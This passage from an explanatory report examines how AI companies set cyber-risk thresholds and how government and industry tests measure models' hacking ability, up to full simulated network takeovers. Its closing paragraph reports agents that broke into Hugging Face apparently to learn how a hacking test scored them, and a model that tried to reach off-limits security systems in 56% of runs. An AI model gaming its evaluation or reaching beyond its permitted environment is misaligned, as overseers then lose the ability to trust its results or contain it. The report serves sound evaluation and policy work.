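which is Meta's cut-off. If the model stays below 75% in every category of simple challenge, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower" for these two outcomes. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and does not deploy it until testers have tried harder and more realistic tasks. One example of a result that would confirm the rating is a complete attack on a simulated corporate network that sets off no alarms. Another is working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

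Meta deliberately set the starting bar low because it designed the early tests to rule out a danger. Allowing ten attempts is lenient for an attack on a real network, where nine failures might alert the defenders, but realistic for an attacker who searches a copy of some software for flaws at home.

Meta has changed both the threshold and the required response since the first version in February 2025. The older wording, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, described complete automation of an attack on a fully patched network with the best available protection. Now a substantial contribution to an attack on a typically protected organisation is enough, so a weaker model can reach the threshold. But Meta also made the responses milder, replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level and "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level. In *Scaling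 How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "more rigorous", which is a fair description of the lower threshold but not of the milder responses.

### Choosing tests by the attacker's costs

Experts in a workshop may misjudge what holds attackers back. To reduce this problem, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) starts from real cases in which attackers used AI. It derives typical attack chains from those cases, then selects tests according to where AI would cut attackers' costs most.

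In a hypothetical example, a gang spends 200 hours on a typical break-in: 20 choosing a victim, 30 getting in, 30 exploring the network and 120 adapting its tools so that the victim's defences don't recognise them. A model that chose victims instantly would save 20 hours, or 10% of the work. A model that halved the time spent adapting tools would save 60 hours, or 30%, and the gang could attack about 1.4 times as many victims with the same staff. A mediocre score on a test of adapting tools would therefore matter more than a very high score on a test of choosing victims.

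Evaluators may set different priorities depending on whether they count hours or estimate chances of success. Counting hours mainly captures how much AI increases the number of attacks, while estimating chances of success captures how much it increases the number that succeed. Hours are probably the better guide for extortion gangs, which already know how to complete an attack. The chance of success is more informative for sabotage of a power station, which few groups can carry out however much they spend.

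Real cases show evaluators what attackers do, but they are biased toward the stages of an attack where AI already works, because that is where attackers use it. A stage where today's models are useless may hardly appear, even if a better model would make the greatest difference there. An evaluator who relied only on past cases might also have missed the idea of stealing AI companies' digital keys to pay for an attack until attackers did it.

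### From plausible to observed

Evaluators' lists of capabilities are guesses about what would help an attacker. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes three kinds of evidence for testing these guesses: plausibility (whether a system could carry out a malicious task at all), performance (how well it does so) and observed use (whether anyone uses it that way in practice).

Research on AI propaganda has passed through all three stages. The use became plausible once GPT-3 had written a single convincing propaganda article. The later experiment on 8,221 Americans measured performance by comparing GPT-3's articles with those of real propagandists. DCWeekly's switch to AI in 2023 was a case of observed use.

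Developers can test before release whether a malicious use is plausible, usually by red-teaming, in which people act as hostile users. But a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, because a better prompt, an extra tool or the chance to retry may reveal an ability that testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, and cite research in which telling a model to take a deep breath improved its performance. They therefore suggest a safety margin. For example, if further training typically adds ten percentage points to a score and the danger begins at 75%, an evaluator should start to worry at 65%.

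Performance tests take longer but are more informative, since an attacker is more likely to use a model that works cheaply and reliably than one that succeeded only once. They also require comparing the model with other methods, including human work, which helps evaluators assess marginal risk.

Observed misuse shows whether attackers want a capability, but this evidence comes late and misses attackers who hide well. It can still improve earlier tests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches real attacks that Anthropic had investigated to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used database of attackers' tactics and techniques. Evaluators can compare a mapping like this with their tests to find techniques that attackers use but no test covers.

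The threats to infrastructure and social cohesion are at different stages in this scheme. The exploit_agent that Google discovered is an observed use of AI to find and exploit flaws, though only flaws that a software update had already fixed. In Monterrey, an attacker used AI to look for a way into a water utility's controls and failed, so there is evidence of an attempt but not of good performance. A swarm of agents that turns a community against itself is still only plausible. All three are reasonable concerns, but evaluators should not claim equal confidence about them.

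### How companies word their cyber thresholds

A capability threshold turns this analysis into a rule by setting how much ability is too much. Its wording determines who has to take part in a test, what they attack and what counts as improvement. The table compares five companies' thresholds on these points. OpenAI's wording comes from the April 2025 edition of its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, and Google's comes from the April 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The wording for Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon is as Jackson and colleagues recorded it in January 2026. Anthropic replaced its policy a month later, so its row shows the wording of the earlier policy.

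| Company and level | Whose ability increases | Against what target | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened targets", or flaws useful in real operations | Existing bottlenecks to larger operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model's own, with tools but without human help | Many well-protected critical systems, or other hardened targets | Nothing; the level is absolute |
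| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Not stated | Not stated; the attacks are "sophisticated" and "destructive" | Not stated |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Not stated; the attacks have "high impact" | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | A person of low to medium skill | Targets that include critical infrastructure | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert | Major vulnerabilities for the former, hardened targets for the latter | Not stated |
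| Amazon, Critical | A moderately skilled person, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | New, high-value vulnerabilities | Other publicly available research or tools |

Evaluators can tell from Microsoft's and Amazon's wording whom to recruit for a test. They could, for example, give a model to computer science students and measure what they achieve. Google's wording doesn't specify this, so the same model might cross the threshold when tested with novices but not with experts who have little left to learn.

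OpenAI has since specified an actor in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The framework has three cyber tiers. Tier 3 resembles the Critical level. Tier 2 resembles High but refers to uplift for "small organizations". Tier 1 covers both help equivalent to public resources and material help with known attack methods.

A real case shows how hard the tiers are to apply. The criminal who used an AI agent against 17 organisations in a month relied on familiar techniques, and OpenAI gives "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" as an example of Tier 1. But the agent also multiplied the number of attacks one person could carry out, and OpenAI gives the ability to automate and scale up existing cyberattacks as an example of Tier 2. Two careful evaluators could therefore agree on the facts and still place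 the model in different tiers.

The baseline evaluators compare a model against matters as much as the actor they consider. Amazon asks whether its model adds anything to other publicly available research and tools. If a competitor releases a model that finds high-value flaws, an equally good Amazon model might no longer cross the threshold, even though the world has become more dangerous. Google avoids this problem by using a world without generative AI as its baseline.

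Google does consider competitors' models when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold. It reasons that if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk, because attackers could already use the others. So Google uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and one that shifts as other models are released to decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Taking other models into account is defensible, but if every company does it, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

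### What follows when a model crosses

A company rarely has to abandon a model that crosses a threshold. At the High level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it intends to release the model. OpenAI invoked this rule in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this finding and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run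 of one type and began rewriting its framework.

Google sets an "alert threshold" meant to warn its staff before a model reaches the actual capability threshold. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model has reached the capability threshold, Google's staff write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept the safety case before external release. For misuse, Google does not require this review for further development or use by its own staff. Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model.

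Meta allows deployment at the high level once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. At the critical level, it applies the same standard to further development.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found conditions for halting development plans in eight company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but not Amazon's. These conditions leave much to judgment because someone in the company has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

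### Five criteria and two threats

A company must also decide which dangers deserve a threshold. OpenAI adopted five criteria for this in April 2025, and a capability must meet all of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's four conditions are nearly the same, but they cover measurability by requiring that testers can simulate the path to harm.

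Finding software flaws meets these criteria fairly well:

- **Plausible.** An attacker who finds an unknown flaw in popular software can break into many organisations at once.
- **Measurable.** Testers can give a model a real program and check whether the attack it writes works.
- **Severe.** OpenAI's governance framework counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. NotPetya cost about ten times that amount. The Preparedness Framework may use a different definition.
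- **Net new.** Intelligence agencies found unknown flaws long before AI could. The new element would be a small group doing so quickly and cheaply, which is why the condition refers to the actor and the cost as well as the outcome.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** A self-copying program can do its damage within hours, long before most victims install a repair.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, disputes the last point. It calls cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because attackers would probably start on a small scale and the company could notice and withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for a hosted model with good monitoring, but it depends on the early attacks being small and does not work for an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

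Mass persuasion meets the criteria less well, although it is plausible that a covert campaign could deepen hostility enough to cause violence or wreck an election. Whether a persuasive model leads to that result also depends on distribution, repetition and how other people behave, and no tester can simulate all of this. Testers can measure only part of the process, such as how far a chatbot moves the opinions of paid participants in a conversation. Severity also has no obvious unit, because deaths and property losses do not capture the harm done when a population stops believing accurate news.

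Evidence on the other two criteria has changed or is mixed. When OpenAI chose its criteria, it could argue that skilled human propagandists already did whatever a model could. Hackenburg's experiments, in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters, have since weakened that argument. On speed, the AI's effect on opinion fades within months, which supports OpenAI's position. But people cannot take back their votes once the effect fades, so a false story that spreads two days before polling could do sudden and irreversible harm even if it influences opinion only briefly.

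### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in the same April 2025 edition, leaving biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it described its aim as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In its later governance framework, OpenAI explains that it believes monitoring after release and other system-level measures often address influence operations better than testing a model beforehand.

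Evidence from real campaigns gives this view some support. A request for a comment about a politician looks much the same whether it comes from a citizen or from an operator with 500 false personas. The two differ in their pattern of use, which is how OpenAI identified Sneer Review and High Five, but monitoring cannot find an operator who has downloaded an open-weight model.

Google reached a different conclusion five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google added "harmful manipulation" to the document. This category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google told Axios it had developed new tests with human participants. The later experiment on 10,101 people in three countries is an example of what such tests can measure.

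In its framework, Google calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory". It expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than harm in other domains, and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI could cite the same beliefs as reasons to exclude persuasion, because its criteria require harm that is sudden or cannot be remedied. Google instead identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum ability each requires, so a slow harm can qualify. The slower pace affects only how much Google thinks developers should spend on preventing model theft.

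The European Union includes manipulation because its AI Act defines systemic risk broadly. The definition covers foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole, and the harm does not have to be sudden. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance with the act, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside cyber offence. Legislators, unlike a company's safety team, can also require attention to a danger before anyone has a good test for it.

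OpenAI's governance framework is partly a response to that code, so it covers the subject again. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and names influence operations and election interference. OpenAI sets tiers for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. In practice, the two companies now disagree more about whether tests before release can provide useful information about the danger than about whether it exists.

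Neither approach yet gives evaluators a good measure of a model's ability to sow division. Google's threshold describes changes that occur "over the course of interactions with the model", which fits a chatbot that persuades its user. But the people who read Sneer Review's comments never interacted with the model that wrote them. A model could be excellent at writing both sides of a fake quarrel and remain far below Google's threshold. An evaluator using Meta's method would start with an outcome, such as rising hostility in a town, identify the likely obstacle as maintaining believable accounts, and test whether a model can do that.

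### Vague words and self-set limits

Much of the criticism concerns words such as "material", "meaningful" and "severe". Amazon refers to "material uplift", Microsoft to "meaningful uplift" and Google to "sufficient uplift", and none of the wording in the table includes a number. Meta defines a substantial contribution as "a material factor", which is also undefined. If a model raises a gang's chance of success from 5% to 7.5%, the gang succeeds 50% more often, but the chance of any one attack succeeding rises by only 2.5 percentage points. A company could call that increase material or immaterial without breaking its own rule.

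Jackson and colleagues quote a more precise threshold from the policy of Magic, a small AI company. Under it, a model is critical if, among other things, it cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less. This gives testers something specific to look for, but they also need to know what such an attack costs today, which is hard to establish because criminals do not publish their spending. Jackson and colleagues favour quantitative thresholds with stated uncertainty, an approach that moves evaluators from testing abilities to estimating risk.

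The word "automating" in OpenAI's High threshold causes a different problem. The commentary on OpenAI's framework points out that AI might massively help human hackers before it can automate their work, and that the threshold could miss this. The concern seems justified, because in the GTG-1002 campaign AI did most of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate, while people still directed it.

Companies also set the thresholds that apply to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A policy combining the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the science does not fully explain the low scores. Every company scored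 below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk against their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry.

Those scores measure what companies had written, not how they behave, and they predate the 2026 revisions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that discretion may be practical when nobody knows what the next model will do. Google similarly writes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. Even so, outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's promise if they cannot tell whether the company has kept it.

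California law may encourage developers to write vague frameworks. Stelling and colleagues write that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Missing a precise number is much easier to detect than failing to provide "appropriate" safeguards, so a company that commits to a number runs a greater risk of being fined. Legislators could reduce this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain.

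Outside review would help too, but Goldstein and Sastry note a drawback to every arrangement. Employees know the models best but may play down risks if they think the company wants to release a product. External testers have broader expertise, but nondisclosure agreements may stop them from speaking publicly. An independent body could oversee both, provided it had enough staff and access. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes several of Google's changes but criticises the company for not saying when outside experts will take part, what they will see or who can block a release.

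### Abilities that defenders need

A capability threshold also affects people who use the capability for defense. Software companies need models that can find flaws, and penetration testers need models that can carry out realistic attacks. If a developer responds to a high score by making the model refuse such requests, it blocks these users as well as criminals, who may switch to an open-weight model.

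When a model reaches Meta's cyber threshold, the company says it will study how much the model's abilities help attackers and defenders in practice, given their skill, money and motives. It will also consider giving defenders, such as major software providers and widely used open-source projects, access that others do not get. That could give them time to fix flaws before attackers find them, if customers install the fixes promptly.

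How much a capability threshold hurts defenders depends on which ability the evaluator chose. Finding software flaws has so many legitimate uses that a developer whose model scores high can do little except decide who gets access. Few legitimate users need to run tens of thousands of realistic accounts that get past a platform's verification, or to evade money-laundering controls. When a threat scenario depends on both kinds of ability, a developer can disrupt the attack by restricting only the one defenders don't need.

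## How are cyber capabilities tested, and what do the results show?

Tests of a model's hacking ability range from exam questions to simulated company networks that the model has to take over without help. Simple tests are cheap and easy to repeat but leave out most of an attack. Realistic tests cost more, so evaluators run them fewer times. By December 2026 the strongest models had solved the hardest simulated network yet built by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), although nobody was defending that network.

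### From exam questions to real software

Knowledge tests consist of questions about computer security, often multiple-choice. A model that can explain how a firewall works may still be unable to get past one, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could carry out an attack.

Capture-the-flag puzzles require a model to break into a system to find hidden text. Cybench, which Stanford researchers released in 2024, collects 40 such puzzles from four competitions for human hackers. Each answer is either right or wrong, so evaluators can compare models from different years without relying on anyone's opinion. However, puzzles become less reliable as they age, because a model's training data may include them or their solutions. This is called contamination, and it means the model may remember an answer instead of working it out. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*,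 by the AI testing company Irregular, charts the rise in Cybench scores, including some older models' scores that had to be lowered because of contamination.

AISI has its own puzzles, graded by difficulty. No model could solve the expert ones before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, solved 73% of them, according to AISI. It solved more than 85% of the easier "apprentice" puzzles, about the same as several rivals, as UC Today reports. The easier puzzles no longer distinguish well between the best models.

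Even an expert puzzle tests one skill at a time, whereas an intruder has to combine many. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) also points out that real attacks are much simpler than most of these puzzles, because criminals want easy money. So a model that fails the hardest puzzles might still be very useful to an extortion gang.

Other tests use flaws from real programs. CyberGym, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects. The model receives the program's code and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. BountyBench covers 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies paid rewards to the people who reported them. Models try to find, exploit or repair each flaw.

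These tests show whether a model can handle large, real-world programs, not just puzzles designed for testing. But triggering a flaw that has already been described is easier than discovering one. An attacker with a working exploit also still has to find an organisation that runs the vulnerable program, get access to its systems and use that access to achieve their aim.

### The Last Ones

A cyber range tests these stages together by giving the model a simulated network and asking it to carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates the theft of data from a company. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, spread across several machines and parts of the network. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The network is small and weakly defended, the model starts with access to the network, and the designers planted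 a route to the goal.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A small improvement on each step can produce a large improvement in results like these. Suppose, as a simplification, that the steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time will finish

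0.963<sup>32</sup> ≈ 30%

of its attempts. If it succeeds at each step 98.4% of the time, it will finish about 60%. Two models can therefore look almost identical on single puzzles and perform very differently over a whole attack.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the two results alone do not prove the newer version of Mythos Preview is better than the older one. The change from no completions by any model to several completions is much stronger evidence of progress.

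Results also depend on how much computing power a model can use during an attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI observed no plateau. A model that fails within an evaluator's budget might therefore succeed for an attacker who can pay for more or longer attempts.

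### An industrial range and a faster trend

AISI's other range from that period, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but models took longer to solve it, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, half as often as it finished The Last Ones. AISI describes its ranges from this period as undefended, so the result doesn't show whether a model could complete the attack while engineers tried to stop it.

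AISI also estimates how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. It measures length by how long a human expert would need for the task. AISI first estimated that the length doubled every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of

2<sup>12/8</sup> ≈ 2.8 hours,

and the second to tasks of

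2<sup>12/4.7</sup> ≈ 5.9 hours.

METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, which somewhat supports the faster estimate. But AISI based its figure on a narrow set of tasks, and the newest models soon exceeded the trend. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's tests. When models pass nearly every test, evaluators can tell that they have improved but can't measure by how much.

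### Why OpenAI rated Astra as Critical

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September, following its August warning. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

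OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100%. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. On this version, Astra took control of its target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two V8 flaws that nobody had reported. Training data is unlikely to explain that result, since there was no published solution for Astra to remember.

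Security experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, both well protected. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

This is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit serious flaws. It is less complete evidence for the first condition, which requires success against *many* critical systems, because OpenAI's announcement covered only a few targets and included no success rates for the expert-led tests. The announcement also included little evidence on the second condition, since compromising a browser is not the same as carrying out an attack on a company.

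OpenAI probably had enough reason to apply the designation without proof. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and waiting would have meant treating a possibly Critical model as a less dangerous one. The designation was expensive for OpenAI, so the company is less likely to have been exaggerating for publicity, though it could also benefit from being known for the most capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later.

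### Zero Energy

The best outside evidence came three months later, from a range that AISI had designed to be much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the released Astra and its successor both took over a network with no planted route to the goal.

Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The network has separate areas for office work, administration and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists its protections, which include a dedicated computer for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. AISI told the model to obtain an administrator's credential for the research area and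 gave it no hints.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical problem stopped one further run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by its successor took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be a very large improvement on a model that never succeeded.

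"We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. How the models succeeded is at least as important as their score. When they could not immediately break into a system, they formed hypotheses about it, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian account, reports that AISI considered this behaviour support for OpenAI's Critical designation. The behaviour is directly relevant to the second condition because the models had only a general goal and had to work out for themselves how to reach it.

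Because of a mistake in the network's setup, the models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside. They still had no passwords, but the test does not show that they could have got in from the internet. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others inside in the next version, to test separately whether models can break in and what they can do once inside.

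Some of the range's other differences from a real company made it easier to attack, and others made it harder. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' security features, and the systems lacked any software fixes issued since September 2026, which helped the models. But Zero Energy had no real employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old equipment that intruders often exploit. The range also left out the cloud services that most companies use, which would give an attacker different obstacles and opportunities.

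Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves, because organisations often protect them poorly.

### Plans for attacks on water and power

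Zero Energy contained no pumps or power lines. The most widely reported result of 2026 on attacking such equipment came from Frenos, a security company that tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts.

Frenos gave each model information about the target, the access the attacker already had, the actions available and the objective. The model had to put the actions in an order that would achieve the objective, and the researchers checked the plan in a simulator. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives the individual scores:

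| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three strongest commercial models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other leading commercial models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or find out why the six leading commercial models differed so much. The weaker three may have been bad at planning or may have refused some requests.

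The study also distinguished coverage (the share of attack routes on which a model succeeded at least once) from consistency (the share of all attempts that succeeded). A model that succeeded on each of 20 routes in one attempt out of five would have 100% coverage and 20% consistency. Coverage matters more to an attacker who can check plans privately and discard the bad ones, while consistency matters more if a bad plan would alert the defenders.

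A successful plan is still far from a successful attack. The criminals in the earlier example, who want to black out a city, had a 5% chance of working out which commands would cut the power. Frenos's 90% can't replace that 5%, because Frenos supplied information that the criminals would have had to discover or steal. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown AI choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

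Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results because it sells simulated attacks on industrial systems to companies that want to test their defences. In July it announced a partnership with the larger security company Claroty (2026) to offer these simulations to more customers. This does not make the scores wrong, and Frenos was open about the study's main limits, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the scores. A utility that read only the 90% figure could easily believe its plant was in more immediate danger than the test could show.

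Booz Allen, a consulting firm and US government contractor, came closer to testing an attack. It built a mock factory with hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the testers told the AI models which parts of the network to attack but gave them no engineering documents. The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to go from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. In the last test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it after waiting for a person to approve the movement.

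The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to change what the operators saw on their screens but edited the wrong version. It detected the failure, identified the cause and succeeded on another attempt. This makes it less likely that general-purpose models will fail simply because industrial systems are unfamiliar. Still, the models relied mostly on the devices' ordinary functions and factory-set passwords, and a lab has few of the undocumented changes found in a working plant.

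Causing a national disaster is also much harder than moving one arm. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, or 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours, so the American blackout would have to be roughly 12,000 times as large. GovAI found no single technical skill that would be a barrier to such an attack. The main constraint appears to be operational, and tests of planning or of attacks on one small plant can measure only part of it.

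### People with and without AI

In the tests so far, the models have worked almost entirely alone, but many attackers would work with them. To measure uplift, evaluators have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't.

Suppose researchers recruit 200 computer science students and randomly assign half of them to use an AI model, while the rest use only search engines and ordinary tools. All of them attack the same simulated network. If 30 of the 100 students with the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 100 without it, the model has raised the success rate by 18 percentage points, or made it 2.5 times as high. A threshold about low-skilled attackers requires this kind of evidence, because a puzzle score or a model's solo run on a simulated network has no comparison group.

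A trial like this takes months to prepare, and developers may have released a stronger model by the time it ends. Students may also be less persistent than criminals, who have money at stake, or they may be more skilled than many criminals. A result for students also may not hold for experienced hackers, who are scarcer and more expensive to recruit.

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, though it noted that a person steering the model might improve the result. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes less formal evidence. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, which took far less time than it would have without Claude. The researchers were specialists looking for weaknesses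 to repair, so their experience suggests that AI can speed up experts, but it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

### What makes a score too high or too low

The absence of defenders is probably the most important reason why range scores could overstate the danger. Snehal Antani runs Horizon3, a company that tests networks by attacking them. He says that AI attackers took the bait in 92% of cases when his company planted decoys such as false passwords, compared with 37% for expert human testers. If a network had three decoys and an attacker reacted to each independently, a human expert would avoid all of them

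0.63<sup>3</sup> ≈ 25%

of the time, and an AI attacker only about 0.05% of the time. Antani gave these figures to Kantrowitz, in *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, an interview that Horizon3 sponsored, so they need independent confirmation.

A triggered decoy stops an attack only if someone reacts in time. Booz Allen found that defensive software slowed the models or flagged their activity, but the models often found another way. If an attacker can get from the outer defences to the controls in 16 minutes, a security team that takes an hour to decide whether to shut down a system would be too late. Evaluators could learn more by adding human defenders to a cyber range than by adding another 32 steps for the attacker.

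Switching off a model's safeguards also raises its score, but evaluators do this deliberately. They want to know what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or found a way around its refusals. The public version of Astra is harder to misuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

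1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup> ≈ 59%.

In practice OpenAI's other filters might block the answer, and its staff might ban the account before the tenth attempt. Open-weight models have no such protection, so it is realistic to test them without safeguards. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag four to six months behind the strongest models, and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

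Scores can also be too low because of the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, tracks its progress and feeds the results of each action back to it. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that only Mythos finished an attack on a live network in Booz Allen's first comparison, but a cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models by themselves therefore materially understates the risk. Booz Allen is a contractor that could profit from the faster investment in AI for attack and defence that it favours, but its results support the argument. ARTEX is a harness of this kind, and anyone could download it. A developer could correctly judge a model too weak for a whole attack in June, and a new harness could make the same model capable of one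 in July.

Frenos also used a fairly simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one could have raised the scores. The result could therefore understate planning ability while still greatly overstating how often attacks would succeed.

Finally, a model may not take the test as its designers intended. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to learn how a hacking test calculated their scores. A model that steals the answers gets a high score without solving the puzzles, although the theft may require considerable skill. OpenAI later built a test with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

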